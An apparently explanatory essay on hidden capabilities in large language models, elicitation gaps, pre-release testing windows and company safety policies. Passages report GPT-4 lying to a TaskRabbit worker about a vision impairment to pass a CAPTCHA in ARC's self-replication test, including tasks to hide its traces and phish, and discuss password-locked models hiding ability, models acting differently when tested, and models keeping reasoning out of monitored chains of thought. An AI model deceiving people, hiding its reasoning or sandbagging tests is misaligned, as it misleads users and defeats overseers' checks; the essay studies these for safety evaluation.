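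In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) writes that "no known evaluation or analysis procedure" can rule out surprises like GPT-3's chain of thought. He compares training a new model to buying a mystery box, because the developer knows it will have valuable new abilities but not which ones. He also warns that some serious risks may be impossible to deal with adequately if people discover them only after release.

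Willison, in *4 items tagged “jackclark”*, quotes a statement from 22 March 2023 by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who worked on both the GPT-3 paper and "Predictability and Surprise". Clark says that GPT-4, like GPT-3, has a "capability overhang", meaning that it can do more at release than its developer knows, and that everyone else will discover the rest over the following years. This differs slightly from an elicitation gap, which is specific to a particular test, because a developer can have an overhang just by never testing for something.

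OpenAI had found at least one of the GPT-4 abilities that mattered most, so Clark's further claim that neither OpenAI nor its partners "have a clue" about the true extent of what the model can do is too strong. Bowman mentions that GPT-4 apparently started out able to teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons, and that OpenAI spent significant effort trying to remove this skill.

Bowman's own claim is more careful, and I think it is right, but "rule out" is a very high standard. Drug trials can't rule out rare side effects either, but regulators still approve drugs, watch for problems, and withdraw a drug if they find a serious one. That approach works for AI models only if somebody can still withdraw the model after release.

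### Can a developer take a model back?

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which let customers send prompts to the company's servers and get text back, instead of publishing the model's weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large that few others could afford to run them. And because OpenAI couldn't predict how people would use the models, an API felt "inherently safer" than a release in which "access cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses turned up.

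The third reason is close to the argument about hidden abilities, although OpenAI was thinking about unexpected uses more generally. It was also convenient for OpenAI, because the safer choice was the one that made money. TechTalks saw the release as a sign that OpenAI was becoming, at least in part, a product company. But OpenAI's reason can still be a good one, because if users in July 2020 had found something dangerous, OpenAI could have blocked it, changed the model or closed the service. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't do any of this to their copies, and those people can also train the model further.

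The GPT-3 API was more open than OpenAI intended, because OpenAI could control who got access but had much less control over what they tried. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed it and asked, among other things, how open-ended it was, because open-ended applications are easier to misuse. Yet players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, could steer it onto any subject. Ganguli and colleagues call this a general back door to GPT-3, and it was one of the places where people discovered that the model could do arithmetic step by step.

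A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few users and adding more if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI launched the API as a private beta for this reason. A small first stage, like a small number of repeated samples, is less likely to find an ability when successes are rare. If one user in 10,000 would find a prompt that brings out a hidden ability, 100 testers will almost certainly miss it, while 10,000 users have a 63% chance of finding it. So the first stage will catch common tricks but probably miss rare ones, unless the testers are much better at searching than ordinary users.

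Competitors limit how long a developer can usefully wait. OpenAI at first called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. According to the Wired article quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020), two recent master's graduates then recreated it, and OpenAI released the original, saying it hadn't seen evidence of misuse. GPT-3 was harder to copy, but Ganguli and colleagues show a burst of models of similar size about a year later, from companies in several countries. Delaying a release is therefore useful only if somebody uses the time to look for problems or prepare for them.

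### The case for wider access

People outside OpenAI made all the GPT-3 discoveries in the table's first year, so giving fewer of them access would also have delayed those discoveries. OpenAI says in *Language model safety and misuse* that it learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. It found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that existing evaluations had limitations.

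OpenAI is defending its own business here, but the argument is plausible. A team that tests only for the misuses it can imagine won't learn about the others. However, OpenAI learned these things through an API, where it could see how people used its models and stop misuse. Its experience supports wide access through an API, but is much weaker evidence about whether to publish weights.

Publishing a model's weights would let many more people search for dangers and defences, but it would also give attackers a copy that nobody can take away. Many of the better ways to look for hidden abilities, such as examining a model's internal states or training a small share of its weights, need access that an ordinary API doesn't give. Ganguli and colleagues complained in 2022 that academics usually had to reach the largest models through interfaces that companies controlled. The freely available models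 were 10 to 100 times smaller, and many of the most surprising abilities appear only in large models.

Another argument is that the abilities found after release were mostly harmless. Release decisions should depend on the risk a model adds, and GPT-3's multiplication and GPT-3.5's chess put nobody in danger, since people already had calculators and excellent chess programs. By this standard, a model can have a large overhang of undiscovered abilities and still be safe to release.

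Because these discoveries were harmless, we have good reason not to treat every surprise as a warning, but I doubt they tell us much about the next one. They were harmless partly because the models were weak, and rewording and retrying prompts could bring out something worse in a stronger model. The comparison with existing tools can also change while a model is in use. An ability may help someone with no training a lot even if it adds nothing for an expert.

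### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a model because of an ability the company had already found. Willison (2026) reports that on 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model not on general sale.

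The partners were supposed to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make such a model dangerous also make it invaluable to defenders. The order of access therefore matters, because attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already fixed. An attacker who gets access and a list of unfixed flaws on the same day as the defenders may well exploit those flaws before the defenders fix them.

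*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. The added risk still seems enough to justify a delay, since other developers would probably have reached the same level within a year.

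Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would need strong safeguards against misuse, which neither the company nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that safeguards stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology. Like the tests, any such safeguard has to work for prompts that its designers never tried.

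The Mythos case is almost the reverse of GPT-3's. Tests before release found the ability that mattered, which shows that such tests can justify restricting a model. They give weaker support for releasing one, because an overhang in some other area would look the same as no overhang. Most of the named partners were there to work on software security, so they were much more likely to discover another hacking skill than, say, an unexpected skill in chemistry.

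### What can 30 days find?

In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), the White House asks US agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing new models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", so the public might wait longer than 30 days. Tom's Hardware reports in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

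How much did that cut matter? Suppose a hidden ability is equally likely to come to light on any day of testing. The chance of finding it within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time to discovery:

| Average time to discovery | Found within 30 days | Found within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 95% |
| 180 days | 15% | 39% |
| 600 days | 5% | 14% |

Users found that GPT-3 could do arithmetic step by step between 20 and 50 days after OpenAI opened the API, so the same users might or might not have found this in a 30-day window. If the delay had been the 20 months (about 600 days) that Matuschak describes, they probably would not have found it in that window.

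But the average depends on who is searching and how. A few officials typing prompts will take much longer than thousands of hobbyists, and an automated search could be far quicker. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours, about an eighth of 30 days. With that much computing power, 30 days could be plenty if the testers know what to look for.

The order gives them only a partial answer. It sets up a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models the framework covers. A model with a dangerous skill in biology but modest hacking ability could fall outside the framework. So could a model with strong hacking ability that the benchmark's prompts failed to elicit, in which case the 30 days would never begin. The order also doesn't specify what agencies should test once they have access.

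The framework itself might, but few people have seen it. CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), that the White House had finalised it in August but not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that it was still unpublished and that it was unclear even which models it covered.

The government has already gone beyond the order, which rules out mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, for the Center for American Progress, describes how the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed them from public use. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Approval for a broad launch reportedly came on 8 July.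 Conner argues that this amounts to a licensing system without public rules or a legal basis, and that a president could use it to favour some companies over others.

OpenAI complied with the request but, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. That risk is real and grows with the length of the window, but the benefit depends mostly on the quality of the testing, so 12 days of serious searching would be more useful than 90 days of running a fixed benchmark.

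Testing before release cannot show what a model will do with tools that people build later, so someone also has to keep testing after release. Whether a late discovery helps depends on how the developer released the model. The government forced Fable 5 offline three days after its release, and it came back on 1 July. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have come too late for copies that people had already downloaded. A short testing window is therefore much easier to defend for a model behind an API than for one with published weights, but the executive order sets the same 30-day limit for both.

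## How did safety researchers turn the lesson into tests of frontier models?

The value of a testing window depends on what the testers do in it. Safety researchers began working on how to test models in 2021. They first worried that models were less helpful than they could be, and tests for hidden dangers came later.

### Unused ability as an alignment problem

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra used health advice as an example in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so Cotra thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But GPT-3 responded to a question by continuing the prompt, perhaps in the style of a random internet user, which Cotra called "a strange improv game". On this view, the gap between the advice GPT-3 could give and the advice it did give was a small version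 of the problem of supervising models more capable than people.

The idea that GPT-3 could give better advice than it did was mostly a hunch. Cotra mentioned that certain prompts gave suggestive evidence for it, but didn't measure anything.

Some systems don't have this problem. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go by playing against itself, and every game ended in a clear win or loss, so training could bring out its full ability. Health advice has no such score, and a layperson can't reliably tell the best advice from advice that only sounds good.

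Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model and one more capable. For health advice, these might be laypeople and doctors. Researchers would look for ways to help the laypeople train the model. The doctors would take no part until the end, when they would judge how well the laypeople had done. In effect, this measures an elicitation gap, because the doctors' judgments provide an estimate of what the laypeople's training missed.

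One commenter worried that the problem would be too easy, since anyone could fine-tune GPT-3 on expert medical advice. Keeping the experts' data out of the training prevents this. Another commenter raised a harder objection, that the model may learn to give answers that look good to laypeople but aren't. The commenter compared this to a business owner who can't tell whether a lawyer has written the right contract, a centuries-old problem that people still usually solve by knowing some law.

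The same difficulty affects tests for dangerous abilities when the testers know less than the model. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on solutions from a weaker model, much of the locked models' ability often stayed hidden.

Chen and colleagues also treated unused ability as an alignment problem in 2021. They distinguished a model that can't do a task, which is incompetent, from one that can but doesn't. Their example was the experiment in which Codex wrote worse code when the solved examples in its prompt had subtle bugs than when they were correct. The bugs were ordinary mistakes, such as counting one too many or mistyping a character. With no examples in the prompt, Codex also wrote worse code than it was capable of, so ordinary users were probably missing some of its ability even if their own code was fine.

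The experiment is better evidence of unused ability than of misalignment. To meet their own definition of misalignment, Chen and colleagues also had to show that Codex could tell when a user wanted correct code. In some prompts, they included an instruction to write correct code, and they assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise it. The assumption is very plausible, but they didn't test it.

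The researchers were most concerned that the gap grew with model size. Most faults shrink as a model becomes more capable, but a better model may also be better at continuing bad code with more bad code. They warned that a much more capable model, trained to win users' approval, might write harmful code that looks right even on careful inspection.

### Tests for harm

Chen and colleagues also checked whether Codex could help criminals. It struggled to write the inputs that attackers use to break into databases and servers, but easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a folder, which is one component of ransomware. It was worse at finding security flaws than even simple scanning software. They concluded that Codex didn't make it much easier to start writing malware, but expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding the subtler flaws that scanners miss. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview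 found thousands of serious flaws, which suggests that their prediction was right.

By 2023 OpenAI had brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 for several kinds of harm. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two tests that gave the model, or the person using it, realistic help:

- Experts on weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research without a loss of accuracy, although its answers were often too vague or impractical to use.
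- Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the scientific literature, looking up molecules, planning how to make them, and checking whether a supplier sold them. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar chemicals that were for sale. OpenAI noted that somebody could do the same with a dangerous compound.

A test of GPT-4 without the tools would have missed the chemicals.

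### Could GPT-4 survive on its own?

The best-known test came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a rented server, a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to shut down.

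A "copy" here meant another running program that called the model, so GPT-4 didn't have to steal its weights from OpenAI. GPT-4's tasks included sending a phishing message to a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its own traces on the current server.

Another task was to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, by hiring a human through TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

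According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which draws on ARC's fuller account, the researchers had provided the TaskRabbit login and explicitly suggested hiring somebody. GPT-4 apparently came up with the excuse itself, but many people took the whole episode as a sign that it could scheme its way around obstacles.

How much that matters depends on the danger. The test is decent evidence that GPT-4 could help a fraudster with this kind of lie, because the fraudster could supply the same login and the same suggestion. It is much weaker evidence about whether GPT-4 could survive without human help, since a model acting on its own would have nobody to make the suggestion.

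ARC tested several early versions of GPT-4 and found them "ineffective at the autonomous replication task based on preliminary experiments". It couldn't fine-tune them and didn't have the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version was better at things that had limited the earlier ones, such as solving problems and handling longer texts. It also wrote that "a reliable judgement" of the released model's risky abilities would require ARC to test and fine-tune it.

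This is an unusually honest way to report a negative result. It also means that OpenAI released GPT-4 without a judgement of this risk that it considered reliable. The model's poor performance in the early tests was still somewhat reassuring, and OpenAI could have withdrawn the model.

The warning about versions was justified. Later in 2023, the team reported in *ARC Evals new report* that the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an early version. The quality of the prompts and scaffold also seemed to make a significant difference. The team thought it highly unlikely that "casual users" of the GPT-4 and Claude versions it had tested could get close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning. This conclusion covers only casual users without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the models were incapable of it.

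### Could a determined user make it happen?

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) turned this way of thinking into a general standard in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They came from several AI companies, universities and nonprofits, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. They used "extreme risks" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

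Safety researchers divided the tests into those for dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model could do, and those for alignment, which measure what it tends to do. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Testers therefore have to consider what a model could do for somebody determined to cause harm, even if it behaved well during testing.

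This is why Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluators to do more than ask questions and read the answers. They recommended, among other things, that evaluators should:

- bring latent capabilities to the surface, for example by improving prompts or fine-tuning the model;
- test the model both alone and with tools or other models;
- test it throughout its development, because safety training can hide what the base model can do;
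- deliberately search for cases in which it does something worrying;
- eventually examine how it produces its answers, and rule out that it is only pretending to be safe.

They also pointed out that a user or hired worker can supply an ability the model lacks, as the TaskRabbit worker did with the CAPTCHA.

Developers have since made tests like these part of their safety policies, but "a determined user" is a vague standard. It covers both a teenager with a chat window and a government with stolen weights, who could get very different results from the same model. A negative result is hard to interpret unless the evaluators say which users they had in mind and how much time, money and access those users would have.

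Even a test that meets the standard can't prove that a model lacks an ability. Shevlane and colleagues cite GPT-3's chain of thought as an ability that evaluators might miss. They call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and recommend that developers keep testing after release, partly because users may find new ways to prompt the model.

A prompt or training set that brings out a dangerous ability would also help an attacker do the same with a similar model, so Shevlane and colleagues urge caution about sharing such methods. But outsiders can't judge a negative result without knowing how hard the testers tried to find the ability. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the number of prompts, samples and hours, along with the kinds of training and tools used, but keep the prompts and training data private.

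### From "ineffective" to 0%

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows how these tests had developed by the following year. OpenAI gave GPT-4o suitable tools and tested it on tasks related to autonomous replication, such as setting up an open-source model using a cloud computing account. It simplified some tasks by offering hints or testing only part of the task. GPT-4o completed some of the steps but scored 0% across 100 trials.

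A figure like this is easier to interpret than "ineffective". The calculation for repeated failures puts the average success rate below about 3% with the prompts and tools that OpenAI used. On a set of machine learning tasks from METR, GPT-4o failed all ten trials. This is much weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail ten in a row about 6% of the time.

A model can fail a long task 100 times and still be close to succeeding. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the task about 0.6% of the time, so 100 trials are more likely than not to all fail. If a better scaffold raises its success on each step to 80%, it will complete the task about 11% of the time. Testers who record only complete successes on hard tasks may therefore see nothing but zeros until the model is already dangerous. This is a good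 reason to report the steps that a model completed, and to include easier tasks, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports successes on a different task, in which a system had to copy itself, including all of its model's weights, onto another machine and run there. METR's version of the test didn't require a model to copy its own weights, but it did include acquiring money or computing power. Copying weights that are on a local machine takes a few commands, while earning money online is a much more open-ended problem. The 2025 result therefore doesn't show that ARC underestimated GPT-4, although a system that can copy itself without help has one of the abilities that worried ARC.

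### What outside testers still lack

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argued in May that outside evaluators need white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal activity. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so its answers alone may mislead evaluators.

The timing of tests matters too. In September, Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. A company may use a model internally long before then, and some of the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo Research says testing the final version couldn't have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators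 to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators this kind of access, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but judged that the agreements fell short of the access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. Mowshowitz found that claim plausible, but worried that OpenAI was backing away from Altman's stronger pledge.

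Government testers also depend on agreements with the companies, and any evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason not to offend that company. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It argues that the center isn't independent of industry and concentrates on national security at the expense of concerns such as privacy. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar questions about the independence of private evaluators.

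Researchers who have no agreement with the developer have to use the public product, and its safeguards can make their results hard to interpret. Anyone who tests Claude Fable 5's hacking skills through an ordinary account is also testing the safeguards Anthropic built to prevent hacking. If the attempt fails, the model may have been unable to do the task, or a safeguard may have blocked it.

Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and a filter stops 90% of its attempts regardless of difficulty. An outsider will measure a success rate of 6%. That is a fair estimate for an ordinary customer, but someone who gets around the filter could reach 60%. To measure both rates, a tester needs a version of the model without the filter, or at least a record of which requests it stopped. Giving everyone an unfiltered version would defeat the purpose of the filter, so the company has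 to choose whom to trust with it.

### What did the test measure?

More access wouldn't settle what a result means, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what a safety test measured and which claims that supports. Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, learned to ask this about laboratory experiments. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome. Similarly, a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory instructions may not be able to help a user whose experiment has failed.

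Most of Batalis's examples involve claiming too much from a success, but the same questions apply to failures. ARC tested early versions of GPT-4 in one simple loop, without fine-tuning. The results supported a claim about casual users, and OpenAI was right not to extend it to everyone.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans for outside auditors are further along than the science they depend on. Companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough for an auditor to check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Dangerous abilities are easier to audit, because testers can see whether a model breaks into a test server. But if it fails, the auditor still has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed, and there is no agreed standard for that.

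## How much margin should a risk judgment leave for better elicitation?

There is no agreed standard for how hard testers must try to elicit a capability, so a developer can't be sure how much a test missed, but it can leave a margin for what was missed. For example, if better elicitation typically adds 20 points to a score, a developer should treat a model that scores 15 points below a dangerous level as dangerous. But estimates of how much elicitation adds vary widely, and most companies that once committed to a specific margin no longer do.

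### Putting limits on the gap

Nobody knows the best score obtainable from a model, so testers can only put limits on the elicitation gap. In Kojima and colleagues' maths test, for example, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% when asked directly and 93.0% with eight worked examples. The gap for the direct question was therefore at least 75.3 points and, since no score can exceed 100%, at most 82.3. A tester who knew only the prompt "Let's think step by step", which raised the score to 78.7%, would have put the lower limit at 61 points.

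Testers can estimate the elicitation gap in several ways. They can compare a quick test with a long, careful one, or have a second team try to beat the first team's score. They can plant an ability in a model and measure how much of it a method recovers, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. They can look at how much the scores of older models rose after release.

The record of older models comes closest to the evidence needed for a release decision, because it includes methods that nobody had thought of at the time of testing. But it can mislead, because recent models already reason in writing, so "Let's think step by step" is unlikely to add 61 points again.

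### Prompts measured in computing power

A ten-point gain on a maths test may not be equivalent to a ten-point gain on a trivia test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such gains by converting each into the extra training that would have had the same effect. Suppose developers train a model with computing power C, and a technique such as a better prompt raises its score. If they would have needed C′ to reach that score without the technique, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

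On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights did better with solved examples in its prompt than the version with 175 billion weights did without them. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so the computing power used in training was roughly proportional to the number of weights. Adding examples therefore helped the smaller model more than increasing its training compute by a factor of about 26 (175/6.7) would have. On two other benchmarks, adding examples helped only about as much as doubling the training compute.

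Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques, including these:

| Technique | Gain | Extra training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | About 9 on school maths | None | Up to 10 times |
| Calculator, search and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
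| Agent scaffold for GPT-3.5 | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80 times |
| AlphaCode with a million samples instead of 1,000 | Over 100 on contest problems | None | 1,000 times |

Most of the gains were equivalent to training the model with more than 5 times as much computing power, and many to more than 20 times. The extra training usually took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the original model. Far more people can write a better prompt or add a verifier than can afford to train a model with 20 times as much computing power.

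The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from published papers, and the researchers may have chosen benchmarks on which their technique did well. Google had also trained its largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, which made extra computing power look less useful than it is and chain of thought look better by comparison. The gain from chain of thought was smaller with newer models.

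A huge gain can also just mean that more training hardly helps on a particular test. One calculation method gave a gain of 1.2 million for a model trained on science papers, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these results implausibly high. They also doubt that gains from different techniques multiply, so gains of 9 and 26 probably don't combine to give 234.

The biggest problem with using these figures to set a margin is that they compare results with and without a technique. A tester who has already used tools and written reasoning needs to allow only for techniques invented later. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to predict the gains from such techniques in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but warn that their write-up contains a lot of guesswork.

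### METR's attempts to close the gap

METR measured how much later work improved GPT-4 as an agent. According to Pulse Augur's *METR measures GPT-4 post-training enhancements, finding significant capability gains*, OpenAI's own further training raised the agent's performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then tried different prompts and tools, but the further gains were smaller and not statistically significant. METR suggested that once a developer has competently trained a model to work as an agent, it may be hard for others to make it dramatically more dangerous.

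This is somewhat reassuring about fully trained models, and it fits METR's later finding that commercial scaffolds did no better overall than its own simple ones. But it is one team's experience with one family of models, and a gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The 26 points are a good reason not to rely on tests of an unfinished model, such as those ARC ran on early versions of GPT-4.

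METR's guide deals with the gap partly by having testers work out why a model failed. Some failures are spurious, meaning modest further work would fix them. An agent that keeps typing a command in the wrong format is probably failing spuriously, while one that has misunderstood the problem probably isn't. Testers who ignore spurious failures will underestimate the model. But METR warns that testers can also overestimate it by treating real failures as spurious.

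More recent work shows that a little training can still change a measurement. In April 2026 METR reported on how well four reasoning models followed instructions about their own chain of thought. This matters for safety because a model that controls its written reasoning can keep things out of it. After the models were fine-tuned on small datasets, their average score on a different kind of task rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

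### A worked example

Suppose a company will restrict any model that could score 50% on a test of some dangerous skill. Its new model scores 35%, and past improvements in elicitation each added between 10 and 20 points. Whether the model passes depends on the margin:

| Margin (points) | Score with margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | Passes |
| 10, the smallest past gain | 45% | Passes |
| 15, the middle of the range | 50% | Reaches the threshold |
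| 20, the largest past gain | 55% | Fails |

The model passes with any margin below 15 points. If the next gain is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 20 points, it has a 50% chance of taking the model to the threshold. A company that wants to be reasonably sure should therefore restrict the model now. A company that uses the smallest past gain as its margin can still release the model and truthfully say that it left a margin.

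The 35% is itself uncertain. If it comes from 100 tasks with one attempt at each, the 95% range is about 26% to 44%. At the top of that range, even a 10-point gain would take the model past the threshold. With 1,000 tasks, the range narrows to about 32% to 38%, and a 10-point gain from any score in that range would leave the model below the threshold.

Judgments about failures can matter just as much. Suppose the testers decide that 10 of the model's 65 failures were spurious and count them as successes. The score rises to 45%. If they decide that 20 were spurious, it rises to 55%, and the model fails the risk assessment even without a margin.

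The choice of unit also matters, because percentage points are a poor guide when the earlier models scored close to zero. METR's fine-tuning added only 5.9 points, which would fit inside a 10-point margin, but it more than tripled the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). The same change in odds would raise a score of 35% to about 63%.

How long the margin has to last depends on how the model is released. If one improvement arrives every six months and the gains add up, the model will reach 45–55% after six months and 55–75% after a year. A company that offers the model through an API and retests it every six months has to allow for only one improvement, if it would actually restrict the model after a bad result. If it publishes the weights instead, it has to allow for every improvement anyone ever finds, so a gap of 15 points would be much too small. Davidson and colleagues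 similarly suggest that developers who monitor how people use a model, and can step in, may need a smaller margin.

### What the policies require

AI companies' safety policies typically set thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog that shows how its rules on testing have changed since 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with part of the AI Act by following a code of practice from July 2025, whose rules on dangerous abilities are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. "Effective compute" in this table counts better training methods as well as more computing power:

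| Policy | Elicitation effort | Margin | When tests are due again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1% of compute | Sixfold in effective compute | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Match what likely attackers would do | Informal estimates of future gains | After a fourfold rise, or six months |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | No figure | Risk reports every three to six months, with extra analysis of much more capable models |
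| OpenAI, 2023 | Tailored prompts and fine-tuning, without safeguards | No figure | After each doubling of effective compute |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Best available scaffolds, few refusals | No figure, but results count as a lower bound | For each new frontier model, and after major changes in how people can use one |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | State-of-the-art methods, as a goal | An early alert level | After a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress |
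| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Scaffolds and other aids | An early alert level | Regularly, and more often if progress speeds up |
| EU code, 2025 | State of the art, matched to likely misusers | "Appropriate", allowing for under-elicitation | Before release, after material changes, and generally every six months for the most capable models |

Anthropic's sixfold buffer had to cover both growth between tests and better elicitation. A company that tests after every fourfold increase may let a model grow almost fourfold before testing it again, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for better elicitation. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave larger gains than that, though a careful tester would already have used some of them.

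The 2023 policy had another safeguard. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore have met the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%, by succeeding once in ten tries on half of the tasks and never on the rest.

Anthropic had trouble following these rules. In October 2024 it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain of thought or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had also finished one round of testing three days late, and used the extra time to improve elicitation. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, and lengthened the interval between rounds of testing to six months so that testers wouldn't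 have to rush.

It also dropped the numbers, because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". That was probably true, but uncertainty about how large the buffer should be is no reason to think a small one is enough. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had left a sixfold buffer, as Anthropic's own review shows. It is much harder to check whether a model is "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, the condition in the May 2025 policy.

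The EU code has the same weakness. *A call for better risk modelling* points out that the code often refers to "state-of-the-art" and "appropriate" methods instead of prescribing particular ones, and describes this as a chance for outside researchers to raise the standard. The wording lets the requirement rise as methods improve, which a fixed list would not. But until researchers agree on what the state of the art is, developers have a lot of room to decide for themselves.

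Developers' own reports show how different that can look in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what eight companies disclosed about models from that year:

- Anthropic reported up to five attempts on some virology questions, and used versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained only to be helpful, which refuse less.
- OpenAI reported 12 attempts on hacking challenges for GPT-5. It also used custom training, scaffolds and special prompts, but didn't specify which tests used which.
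- Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts on hacking tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For most of the other companies, the institute found no mention of elicitation.

The number of attempts matters when a model fails every time. After 12 straight failures at a task, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below 22%. After 50, the limit is about 6%. A reader told only that two models "failed" the same task could easily miss this difference.

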